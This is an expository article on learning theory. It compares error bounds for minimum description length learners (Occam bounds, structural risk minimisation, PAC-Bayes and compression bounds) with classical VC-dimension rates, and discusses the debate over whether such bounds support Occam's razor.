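# Learning bounds for minimum description length, compared with classical statistical learning theory

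## Learning from samples, VC dimension and code lengths

Minimum description length (MDL), introduced by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen in 1978, is a principle for choosing among explanations of data. A learner that follows it picks the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the explanation itself. Statistical learning theory dates from the 1960s. Its central problem is how many random examples a learner needs before its errors on new cases come close to those of the best predictor available. It usually measures complexity by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is a property of a whole class of predictors. MDL instead measures the complexity of each predictor separately, in bits. Comparing the two theories means asking whether a learner that minimises description length learns from random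 samples about as fast as the classical results allow.

### The learning setting

The simplest case is binary classification. A learner receives m training examples, each pairing an input x (such as the text of an email) with a label y, which is either 0 (not spam) or 1 (spam). A predictor h assigns a label to every possible input. Training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution over input–label pairs, called the source distribution.

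The population error L(h) of a predictor h is the probability that it errs on a new example from the source. Its training error L_S(h) is the fraction of the m training examples it gets wrong. The learner can compute only the training error.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, stress that this setting assumes little about the source of the data but a lot about how it is sampled. Labels may be random even when the input is known. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone who guesses sex from height will be wrong at least 40% of the time at that height. The stronger assumption is that examples are sampled independently, which is reasonable for digits written by many different people but fails in drug discovery, where chemists choose the compounds they think are worth testing.

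For a predictor chosen in advance, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the population error. The estimate can be too low when the learner uses the same examples to choose the predictor. Suppose 1,024 predictors assign labels by independent fair coin flips, so that each has population error 1/2. Any one predictor fits ten training labels perfectly with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A learner that searches through all of them will therefore often report zero training error for a predictor that is no better than chance.

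Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a predictor with the least training error from a fixed class. How well it works depends on the class and on the source distribution. In the realizable setting, some predictor in the class has zero population error, so ERM can always fit every training label. In the agnostic setting, we assume nothing about the source distribution, and even the best predictor in the class may have high population error. We then judge the learned predictor by its excess error, which is its population error minus L*, the population error of a comparison predictor h*. Since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, hence the name "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

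### VC dimension

A class of predictors shatters a set of inputs if, for every labelling of those inputs with 0s and 1s, some predictor in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, and is infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, use thresholds on the real line as their standard example. A threshold predictor outputs 1 when x ≤ a and 0 otherwise. A single input can get either label, depending on the choice of a. With two inputs, no threshold labels the left one 0 and the right one 1, so d = 1 even though there are infinitely many thresholds. Intervals, which output 1 inside and 0 outside, have d = 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label the outer two of three points 1 and the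 middle one 0.

A small VC dimension limits the kind of accident described above. On ten distinct inputs, thresholds produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so the chance that some threshold fits ten coin-flip labels is about 1%. For any class of finite VC dimension d, the number of labellings the class can produce on m inputs grows no faster than a polynomial in m of degree d, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new input.

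*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) lists further cases. Linear classifiers in k-dimensional space have VC dimension k + 1. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log |H|, where |H| is the number of members of H. All logarithms here are to base 2. The class of all computable functions on bit strings and the class of convex sets in the plane both have infinite VC dimension.

### The classical rates

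For a class of VC dimension d, a suitable learner trained on m examples has excess error of order d/m in the realizable setting and √(d/m) in the agnostic setting. The literature mostly states these results as the number of examples that guarantees an excess error of at most ε. For the agnostic setting, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give this number as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant, and ERM attains it. Setting this number equal to m and solving for ε gives an excess error of order √(d/m) when δ is fixed.

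In the realizable setting, a learner that returns an arbitrary predictor with no training errors may need (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so its error after m examples can be roughly (d/m) log(m/d) rather than d/m. Hanneke (2015) removed the logarithmic factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* by using a learner that takes a majority vote.

Ignoring constants, d = 10 and m = 10,000 give d/m = 0.001 and √(d/m) ≈ 0.032. Quadrupling the sample divides d/m by four but √(d/m) only by two. The rates differ because a single mistake is enough to rule out a rival when some predictor is perfect, but when every predictor makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error frequencies, which converge slowly. Even with 2,000 examples, a predictor whose population error is 0.30 typically has a training error that differs from 0.30 by about 0.01.

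The slower rate can also occur without random labels. Ben-David and colleagues study sources where a fixed function, possibly outside the class, determines every label. If predictors in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, as thresholds can, the required sample size still grows like 1/ε². If no two predictors disagree on more than K inputs, it grows like 1/ε up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that grows like the cube root of K for fixed d.

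Matching lower bounds show that no learner can improve on the classical rates in general. For the realizable case, Hanneke cites a bound from 1989. With fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, every learner fails on some source to reach error ε with 99% confidence, for any ε up to 1/8. For the agnostic case, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues bound the largest gap between training and population error in the class, from above and below, by constants times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the sample size.

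These guarantees are uniform, meaning their rate does not depend on the source distribution. They are also worst-case results. Skalse notes that for neural networks the VC bounds require far more data than is needed in practice, because they have to cover every function the network could express, including those nobody will ever want to learn. A complexity measure that distinguishes between predictors in the same class might give better bounds.

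### Prefix codes and priors

Description length is such a measure. A code gives each predictor its own string of bits, a codeword. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without a comma. Here is a prefix code for four predictors of a number x:

| Predictor | Codeword | Length in bits | Prior π(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
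| always 1 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 when x ≤ 5 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 1 when x ≤ 8 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The string 110010 can only mean 110, then 0, then 10.

The description length |h| is the length of the codeword for h. Kraft's inequality limits the lengths that are possible:

Σ 2^(−|h|) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all predictors that have a codeword.

To see why, flip a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The sequence begins with a particular codeword of length |h| with probability 2^(−|h|). It cannot begin with two different codewords, since one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix code does not allow. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths. The inequality matters for learning because it limits how many predictors can have short descriptions.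 As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer.

Kraft's inequality makes a code and a prior interchangeable. A prior π gives each predictor a non-negative weight, with a total of at most 1. Every prefix code defines one through π(h) = 2^(−|h|), as in the last column of the table. In the other direction, any prior yields a prefix code whose lengths exceed −log π(h) by less than one bit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, drops the rounding altogether and allows fractional lengths, which gives the identity

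|h| = −log π(h).

A uniform prior on a finite class H gives every predictor a codeword of log |H| bits. For four predictors, these are the two-bit codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any other prior shortens the codewords of some predictors and lengthens those of others.

The prior π need not express a belief about which predictor is true. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, never sample from π or assume that the true predictor was drawn from it. But the learner must fix the code before seeing the labels, since otherwise it could give the one-bit codeword "1" to whatever turned up. A code fixed in advance is unlikely to achieve much compression by luck. Grünwald calculates that the chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin flips by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This is because short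 codewords are scarce, and the same scarcity allows a predictor's description length to bound its error.

The VC dimension of a class and the description lengths of its members can be very different. The class of thresholds at the positive integers has VC dimension 1. Grünwald gives a code for the integers that uses 2 log k + 1 bits for the number k, so the threshold at 1 takes one bit, the threshold at 1,000 about 21 and the threshold at a million about 41. If thresholds can be at any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but no prefix code can have a codeword for each one, because there are only countably many codewords. The class of computable functions has infinite VC dimension, yet each function has a finite description, which is a program that computes it.

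### Entropy, divergence and the cost of labels

Two quantities from information theory measure how many bits a sequence of labels or errors requires. The binary entropy of a coin that shows 1 with probability α is

H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α).

The entropy H(p) is the average number of bits per flip that the best code needs for a long run of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits when p = 0.1.

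The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coin biases α and β is

KL(α‖β) = α log(α/β) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(α‖β) is the average number of bits per flip that one wastes by coding flips of a coin with bias α as if the bias were β. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the waste is about 0.053 bits. It is zero only when the two biases are equal.

### Rissanen's principle

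Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model of a time series that minimizes the total number of digits needed to write down the observed sequence. This selects both the model's structure, such as its number of parameters, and the values of those parameters. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, that paper coined the term MDL and introduced the two-part code for parametric models, though Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a related method in 1968. A two-part code encodes the model first, then the data using the model. When the model is a probability distribution p, the second part takes −log p(data) bits.

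For classification, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the m inputs, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits h, at a cost of |h| bits, and then indicates which of the m labels h gets wrong. If there are m·L_S(h) errors, the number of places they could occupy is the binomial coefficient C(m, m·L_S(h)), and picking one possibility takes the logarithm of that many bits. The MDL learner therefore minimises

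|h| + log C(m, m·L_S(h)) ≈ |h| + m·H(L_S(h)).

Zhu and Srebro bound the approximation error by log(m + 1) bits. Strictly, the sender must also transmit the number of errors, but if the code uses log(m + 1) bits for this with every predictor, the choice between predictors doesn't change. They also restrict the rule to predictors with a training error of at most 1/2. Otherwise, a predictor that is wrong on every label would look as good as one that is always right, since both make the labels equally easy to transmit.

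Suppose m = 100 and there are three candidate predictors. The first takes one bit to describe and makes 40 errors, which take about 93 bits to list, for a total of about 94. The second is a threshold that takes 21 bits and makes 10 errors, which take about 44 bits, for a total of about 65. The third takes 80 bits and makes 2 errors, which take about 12 bits, for a total of about 92. ERM would choose the third because it makes the fewest errors. MDL selects the threshold because it has the smallest total, about 35 bits less than the 100 bits that the raw labels would take.

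When some predictor of finite length fits every label, authors often simplify the rule to choosing the shortest predictor with zero training error. Yang and colleagues use this version to analyse how language models learn step-by-step reasoning.

Comparing such a learner with ERM requires a replacement for d. The natural candidate is |h*|, the description length of the predictor with which the learner competes. MDL would then match the classical rates if its excess error fell like |h*|/m in the realizable setting and like √(|h*|/m) in the agnostic setting. Here, "learns about as fast" means that the excess error shrinks with the same power of m, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner whose error levels off above L* does not meet this definition. The ignored factors can still matter in practice and are worth reporting. For example, with d = 10 and m = 10,000, a factor of log(m/d)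 makes a bound about ten times larger.

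## How a description length bounds the error of a predictor

An inequality called the Occam bound justifies replacing the VC dimension with |h*|. Its name comes from Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. The bound limits a predictor's population error using only its training error, its description length and the number of examples.

### Deriving the bound

Start with a single predictor h that the learner picked before seeing any data, and let its population error be ε. It labels each training example correctly with probability 1 − ε, so it fits all m of them with probability

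(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A predictor that errs 1% of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of making no mistakes on 1,000 examples. But a learner searches through many predictors, and a bad one may make no mistakes by luck. Let δ be the total probability we allow for this. The main idea is to divide δ unequally among the predictors, so that predictor h, whose codeword is |h| bits long, gets the share π(h)δ = 2^(−|h|)δ. If δ = 0.05, a predictor with a one-bit codeword gets 0.025, and one with a three-bit codeword gets 0.00625.

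Next, find the population error at which the chance of a perfect fit equals this share. Setting e^(−εm) = 2^(−|h|)δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the factor ln 2 ≈ 0.69 converts bits to natural units. If a particular h has population error above this bound, it fits all the labels with probability at most 2^(−|h|)δ.

The last step covers all predictors together. The probability that at least one of several accidents happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. The sum here is δ·Σ 2^(−|h|), and by Kraft's inequality it is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with zero training error satisfies

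L(h) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

Because this holds for all predictors at once, the learner may choose a predictor after seeing the sample. The bound is smallest for the shortest predictor that fits the sample. In the realizable setting, h* also fits every label, so the shortest such predictor has at most |h*| bits. Yang and colleagues state the resulting theorem that the learner's error is at most (|h*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. This is the rate |h*|/m, without the logarithmic factor that can appear for an arbitrary error-free learner in a class of finite VC dimension.

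Requiring high confidence loosens the bound only a little. Setting δ = 0.05 has the same effect as adding 4.3 bits to the description, and setting δ to one in a million has the same effect as adding about 20.

A uniform code describes each of the 1,024 coin-flip predictors from the previous section in 10 bits. With ten examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound for a predictor that fits them all is 0.99, so the perfect fit is almost no evidence that the predictor is accurate. With 100 examples, the bound falls to about 0.10.

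The proof also requires the learner to fix the code before seeing the training inputs, not just the labels. Suppose the correct label is always 1. A learner that knew the training inputs could give a one-bit codeword to the predictor that outputs 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 everywhere else. That predictor makes no training errors, but if inputs rarely repeat, it is wrong on almost every new example.

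Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published an argument of this kind in 1987. Their version does not require the shortest predictor, which can be very hard to compute. In Keinath-Esmail and Louis's account (*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, 2025), an Occam algorithm must find a predictor that fits all the labels and has at most |h*|^c · m^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Because α is below 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the sample, so the bound still goes to zero, though more slowly. With c = 1, α = 1/2 and |h*| = 200, the permitted length at m = 10,000 is 20,000 bits, which is too long to give a useful bound. Bringing the bound down to about 0.014 takes 100 million examples.

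### Predictors that make mistakes

In the agnostic setting even h* may get some labels wrong, so we need a tail bound for the gap between training and population error. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. For a predictor fixed in advance, the training error is lower than the population error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). Giving each predictor the same share of δ and applying the union bound as before yields, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h,

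L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For |h| = 200 bits, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, |h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ) is about 141.6. If h fits every training label, the realizable form bounds its population error by 0.014. If h makes mistakes, the square-root form allows its population error to exceed its training error by up to 0.084, about six times the realizable bound.

The jump from 0.014 to 0.084 comes from the inequality and not from the learning problem, since a predictor with one training error in 10,000 is hardly different from one with none. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that rare errors fluctuate less than common ones. A sharper tail bound, due to Chernoff, uses the KL divergence. If h has population error L(h), its training error is q or lower, for any q below L(h), with probability at most 2^(−m·KL(q‖L(h))). The same division of δ then gives, for every h whose training error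 is below its population error,

KL(L_S(h)‖L(h)) ≤ (|h| + log(1/δ))/m.

To use this inequality, the learner computes the right-hand side and finds the largest L(h) that satisfies it. Both earlier forms follow from the inequality. When L_S(h) = 0, the left-hand side is −log(1 − L(h)), which is at least L(h)/ln 2, and this gives the realizable bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least (2/ln 2)(L(h) − L_S(h))² for any training error, and this gives the square-root form.

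For |h| = 200, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two forms compare as follows:

| Training error | Bound on L(h), KL form | Bound on L(h), square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.184 |
| 0.50 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

The KL form is awkward to read because L(h) is inside the divergence. Write B(h) for (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. A slightly weaker version of the bound is then

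L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √(2·L_S(h)·B(h)) + 2B(h).

If there are no training errors, only the last term remains, and it shrinks like 1/m. When the training error stays well above zero, the middle term dominates and shrinks like 1/√m.

### From the bound to a learning rule

A learner that wants a low population error can minimise an upper bound on it. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), a principle of Vapnik's, does this. It chooses the predictor with the smallest sum of training error and a bound on the gap. Zhu and Srebro write the rule for a countable set of predictors, leaving out constants and the term in δ, as

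minimise L_S(h) + √(|h|/m).

Let ĥ be the predictor that SRM chooses and h any other predictor. By the Occam bound, the population error L(ĥ) is at most the training error of ĥ plus its penalty. Since ĥ minimises this sum, the sum is at most the training error of h plus the penalty of h. The training error of h is close to its population error L(h). Therefore, with high probability, L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + O(√(|h|/m)), where O(·) hides a constant factor and the dependence on δ.

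Using the sharper penalty √(2·L_S(h)·B(h)) + 2B(h) in the same three steps gives

L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + O(|h|/m + √(L(h)·|h|/m)).

Splitting δ between overestimates and underestimates adds one bit to every description. The guarantee then holds against every competitor h at once, so the learner does not need to know which one is best. A short predictor with moderate error and a long one with very low error each give an upper bound on SRM's error, and the tighter bound applies.

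With h = h*, this guarantee gives both target rates from the previous section. The excess error is of order |h*|/m if L* = 0 and of order √(|h*|/m) if L* is a fixed positive number. Between these cases, the first term dominates as long as L* is below about |h*|/m, meaning that h* makes fewer training errors than it has bits. For 200 bits and 10,000 examples, this threshold is an error of 2%.

A finite class is the simplest example. With a uniform code of log |H| bits per predictor, the realizable bound becomes (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/m, the standard result for finite classes. Yang and colleagues point out that the size of the class matters little here, since a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits. At m = 10,000, those bits raise the realizable bound by 0.0014. But a model with a thousand parameters stored at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits, and with 10,000 examples the bound is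 above 1 and therefore useless. No uniform code exists for an infinite class, so infinite classes of finite VC dimension need a further argument.

### How the MDL objective differs

MDL also adds a complexity term to a fit term, but it measures both in bits. Zhu and Srebro study the rule in a general form, with a penalty weight λ:

minimise λ|h| + log C(m, m·L_S(h)) ≈ λ|h| + m·H(L_S(h)).

At λ = 1 this is the two-part code length from the previous section, in which the fit term is the code length for listing the labels that h gets wrong. It also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose someone draws h from the prior π, draws a noise level uniformly between 0 and 1, and flips each label of h independently with that probability. The most probable predictor given the training labels is then the one that minimises the objective at λ = 1. The match is exact up to a term log(m + 1), which is the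 same for every predictor. The fit term therefore corresponds to a model in which errors are random flips independent of the input, whereas the SRM guarantee requires no assumption about where errors come from.

In the realizable setting this makes no difference to the rate. As long as h errs on at most half the examples, listing its errors takes at least one bit per error. The total for h* is |h*|, since it makes no errors. The predictor that plain MDL chooses can't have a larger total, so its length in bits plus its number of training errors is at most |h*|. The bound for predictors that make mistakes then gives an error of order |h*|/m.

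In the agnostic setting, MDL and SRM can differ sharply in how many extra bits they allow for removing a training error. Suppose a predictor has 200 bits and a training error of 10%, with m = 10,000. Correcting one more error shortens the list of errors by log 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, so plain MDL allows up to three extra bits of description to do it. In Zhu and Srebro's version of SRM, one extra bit adds as much to the objective as 3.5 training errors. With a million examples it adds as much as 35, while MDL still allows about three bits per error. SRM's penalty per bit, measured in training errors, grows with the sample because a gap of order √(|h|/m) in the error rate corresponds to √(m·|h|) training errors. To match this, MDL needs a λ that grows roughly like √m. At λ = 1 the penalty is too weak for noisy labels, and the error can level off above L*.

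### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound applies to one predictor at a time. Even if a thousand predictors fit the data equally well, the bound for the one the learner picks still depends on that predictor's full description length. PAC-Bayes bounds make use of the other predictors by letting the learner output a probability distribution Q over predictors, often called the posterior. To label a new input, the learner draws a predictor from Q and uses that predictor's label. L(Q) and L_S(Q) denote the average population error and average training error under Q.

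In place of |h|, the complexity term is the KL divergence from the prior,

KL(Q‖Π) = Σ Q(h) log(Q(h)/π(h)),

where Π is the distribution with weights π(h). A common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy

KL(L_S(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖Π) + log(2√m/δ))/m.

The left-hand side is the divergence between two coin biases, as before. The learner must choose Π before seeing the sample but may choose Q afterwards.

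The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. For a fixed h, the quantity 2^(m·KL(L_S(h)‖L(h))) has an expected value of at most 2√m over random samples. The expected value of its average over the prior is therefore also at most 2√m, and by Markov's inequality that average exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. To move from the prior to any Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of a function f under Q is at most KL(Q‖Π) plus the logarithm of the average of 2^f under Π. The bound follows by taking f to be m·KL(L_S(h)‖L(h)) and using the convexity of the divergence.

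If Q puts all its weight on one predictor, KL(Q‖Π) = −log π(h) = |h|, and the bound reduces to the Occam bound with a small extra term, log(2√m). For m = 10,000 this term is about 7.6 bits, which raises the gap in the example from 0.084 to 0.086. If Q is uniform over N predictors of 200 bits each, the complexity term is 200 − log N. With 2^50 equally good predictors it is 150 bits, because the learner doesn't have to specify which one to use.

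The sum can also become an integral, so PAC-Bayes bounds apply even when no prefix code can give every predictor a codeword. For example, if the prior Π is uniform over thresholds between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform over an interval of width 1/1,000 in that range, then KL(Q‖Π) is about 10 bits.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace this work to Rissanen's principle and credit David McAllester with naming it and proving the first main results, in which the gap shrinks like 1/√m. Matthias Seeger, John Langford and Olivier Catoni later found tighter bounds, which can shrink like 1/m. The guarantee covers the average error under Q, not the error of the particular predictor the learner draws, though Catoni also proved versions for a single draw.

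### Does shortness do any work?

These proofs require only that the learner fix the codeword lengths in advance and that the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. The bound holds regardless of which predictor gets which codeword. A code that gave one bit to a very complicated predictor and a million bits to "always 0" would give an equally valid bound, so it is doubtful whether the Occam bound supports Occam's razor.

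Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, objects that the proof of the description-length bound works because short strings are scarce, and that any other scarce set, even a random one, would do as well. In his example, all classification programs are listed in a fixed order, and only those whose serial number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the sample size are kept. For a sample of 10,000 there are 1,229 such primes. If one of these programs fits every label in the sample, the bound for a finite class puts its population error at about 0.001 or less, with 95% confidence. Yet almost all of these programs are extremely long. The serial number for p = 7 alone takes about 2.3 million bits to write down.

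The LessWrong user cousin_it brought this objection to the forum and concluded that it casts doubt on the importance of MDL. One reply was that any set of N rules comes with a short code, since it takes only log N bits to identify a rule in the set, or 10.3 bits in Shalizi's example. The reply is correct, so scarcity and short description are mathematically the same condition. But much of the objection still stands, because "short" now means only that the rule comes early on a list someone drew up beforehand.

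Another participant asked why any rule in an arbitrary sparse set should fit the data at all. I think this is the better reply, because a valid bound can still be useless. With 1,229 arbitrary programs, all of them will probably have a training error near one half, and the bound then correctly implies that none of them predicts well.

Zhiyi Chi and Stuart Geman similarly pointed out in 1998 that shuffling the code lengths among the functions in any way leaves intact the theorems proving that minimum-complexity estimators converge to the truth. The Occam bound also still holds, because shuffling does not change the Kraft sum. This point is harder to answer than Shalizi's example, because a shuffled code still covers every predictor the original did, including the right one.

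Shuffling the codewords changes |h*|, and with it the number of examples the learner needs. In the code for thresholds at the positive integers, the threshold at 1 has a one-bit codeword. If that threshold is the right one, the realizable bound at m = 10,000 is about 0.0004. If a shuffle gives it a 10,000-bit codeword, the bound is 0.69. Both learners converge eventually, so the difference between them appears in a finite-sample bound but not in a theorem about limits.

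A shuffle is less harmful when no description gets much longer. Yang and colleagues show that if a second language describes every predictor in at most C times as many bits as the first, the description-length term in the bound grows by at most the factor C. Switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Several forum participants treated this overhead as negligible, but cousin_it objected that real samples are finite. Whether the overhead is negligible depends on the sample size m. A translator of 10,000 bits adds 0.69 to the realizable bound when m = 10,000 but only 0.007 when m is a million.

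In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann supports the objection by proving a close parallel to the 1987 result for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, the parallel would justify preferring complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a class with infinitely many representations has no most complex members. They add that an Occam algorithm's search space always includes the target, because the permitted length is never below |h*|, while a set of complex hypotheses may leave it out. A learner that knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest predictors and raise the length limit until one fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not show simple hypotheses to be more credible, and they regard description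 length as a practical way to organise a search.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a qualified version of the razor. Sterkenburg accepts that the simplicity of a single predictor depends on the language used to describe it, and cites Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". The VC dimension of a class does not depend on how its members are described, so Sterkenburg applies the razor to classes. Someone who wants a guarantee that they will come close to the best predictor in a class needs a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. This is a reason to express prior knowledge in the simplest class it allows.

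The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had objected that such theorems give no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, since no class suits every problem and the guarantee is only relative to the chosen class. If prior knowledge did not constrain the choice, the advice would be to use a class with a single predictor, which leaves nothing to learn.

This defence partly carries over to description lengths. In any prefix code, the predictors of at most k bits form a class with at most 2^k members, so its VC dimension is at most k. A learner that penalizes length therefore compares a series of increasingly rich classes, and Sterkenburg's argument justifies a larger penalty on the richer ones. In a preliminary sequel from October 2025, subtitled *Regularization*, Sterkenburg extends the argument to SRM and to trading fit for simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple.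 The choice of language still has to be based on knowledge of the problem. If that knowledge is wrong, the mistake will usually be visible, because every short predictor will have a high training error and the predictors that fit will be too long for the bound to be useful.

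## Minimum description length within one class of finite VC dimension

Sterkenburg's argument turns a prefix code into a series of classes. We can also start with a single class of VC dimension d whose members have codewords, and ask whether MDL learns as fast there as ERM. The VC bound on the gap between training and population error is the same for every member of the class, so, as Sterkenburg notes, ERM also minimises an upper bound on the population error. MDL additionally penalises long codewords, which could help or do harm.

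### Coding the labels instead of the predictor

A class of small VC dimension can contain predictors with very long codewords, or with none. But on a given set of m inputs, many of its predictors assign the same labels. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many different labellings a class of VC dimension d can produce:

number of labellings ≤ Σ C(m, i) for i from 0 to d, which is at most (em/d)^d when m > d + 1.

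Here e ≈ 2.718. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on any set of inputs is at most the number of subsets of those inputs that the class shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma follows because no shattered subset has more than d members.

The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. For any input c, each labelling of the other inputs extends to c in one way or in both, so the total number of labellings is the number on the other inputs plus the number of those that extend both ways. By the induction hypothesis, the number on the other inputs is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. The hypothesis also implies that there are at most as many labellings that extend both ways as subsets they shatter. If they shatter a subset B, the original class shatters B together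 with c, so their number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain c.

For intervals and ten inputs, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Intervals produce exactly that many labellings, one for each run of neighbouring inputs plus the labelling with no 1s.

The lemma gives a code for the labels. A sender and a receiver who both know the class and the inputs can list the possible labellings in alphabetical order, and the sender transmits the position of the correct one. This takes at most d log(em/d) bits, ignoring rounding. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, that is about 114 bits, compared with 10,000 for the raw labels. The code works even for thresholds at arbitrary real numbers, because the sender does not have to specify the threshold.

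### Codes that depend on the inputs

The Occam bound does not apply to this code, because the sender builds it from the training inputs. Such a code can give a short codeword to a predictor that merely singles out those inputs.

A second sample solves the problem. We draw 2m examples, build the code from all 2m inputs, and then split the examples at random into a training half and a test half. The code depends on the inputs but not on the split. Specifying which inputs are in the training half would take about 2m bits, since there are C(2m, m) possible splits.

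Suppose a labelling disagrees with the true labels on k examples in the pool. The probability that all k land in the test half is at most 2^(−k). By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class produces at most (2em/d)^d labellings of the pool. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that fits the training half makes at most

d log(2em/d) + log(1/δ)

errors on the test half. For d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 128 errors, or 1.3%. A bound on the population error costs roughly another factor of two, because a predictor with population error ε makes at least εm/2 errors on the test half with probability at least one half, unless εm is very small.

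The code still must not depend on the training labels. The learner has labels only for the training half, so a code that used them would also depend on the split.

Blum and Langford (2003) turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in *PAC-MDL Bounds*. They observed that the VC bound, PAC-Bayes bounds and several others all relate to the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a web page that lists Langford's papers, adds Occam bounds and sample compression (describing a predictor by a few training examples) to these.

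Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate the theorem. A pool of m + n examples splits at random into m for training and n for testing. A description σ is any string that, together with the m + n inputs, determines a label for each of them. The descriptions need weights that sum to at most 1, such as 2^(−|σ|), where |σ| is the length of σ. Suppose σ gives a wrong labels in the training set and b in the test set. If a random split distributes these a + b errors, the probability that b or more land in the test set is

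Σ C(n, t)·C(m, a + b − t)/C(m + n, a + b), for t from b to a + b.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this quantity is at least 2^(−|σ|)δ for every description σ at once. When this holds, a short description that does well in training cannot do much worse on the test set. The theorem bounds errors on the n test examples, not the population error, but a description can be anything that determines labels.

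The weights may depend on the pooled inputs but not on the split. For trained neural networks, Yang, Shi and colleagues use a code that depends on the training inputs, so they encode the split as well. This adds log C(m + n, m) bits, which is enough for the condition above to hold even when b = n, so the theorem does not exclude a network that gets every test example wrong.

### Counting mistakes in bits

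In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (1994), Haussler, Kearns and Schapire connect code lengths to VC dimension without a second sample. They wanted to relax three pessimistic assumptions in the VC bounds: the hardest target, the hardest input distribution and the worst predictor that fits the data.

In their basic model, the target is drawn at random from a prior that the learner knows, and the labels contain no noise. The learner predicts each label before seeing it. Among the predictors that fit all the labels so far, let p be the share of prior weight on those that output 1 on the next input. The next label then carries H(p) bits of information on average.

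A Bayes learner predicts the label with the larger share of the weight, so it errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). A Gibbs learner draws one of the remaining predictors at random according to its weight and uses its label, so it errs with probability 2p(1 − p). For every p,

min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ H(p)/2.

At p = 0.1, the three quantities are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.23. Both learners therefore make at most half a mistake per bit of information on average.

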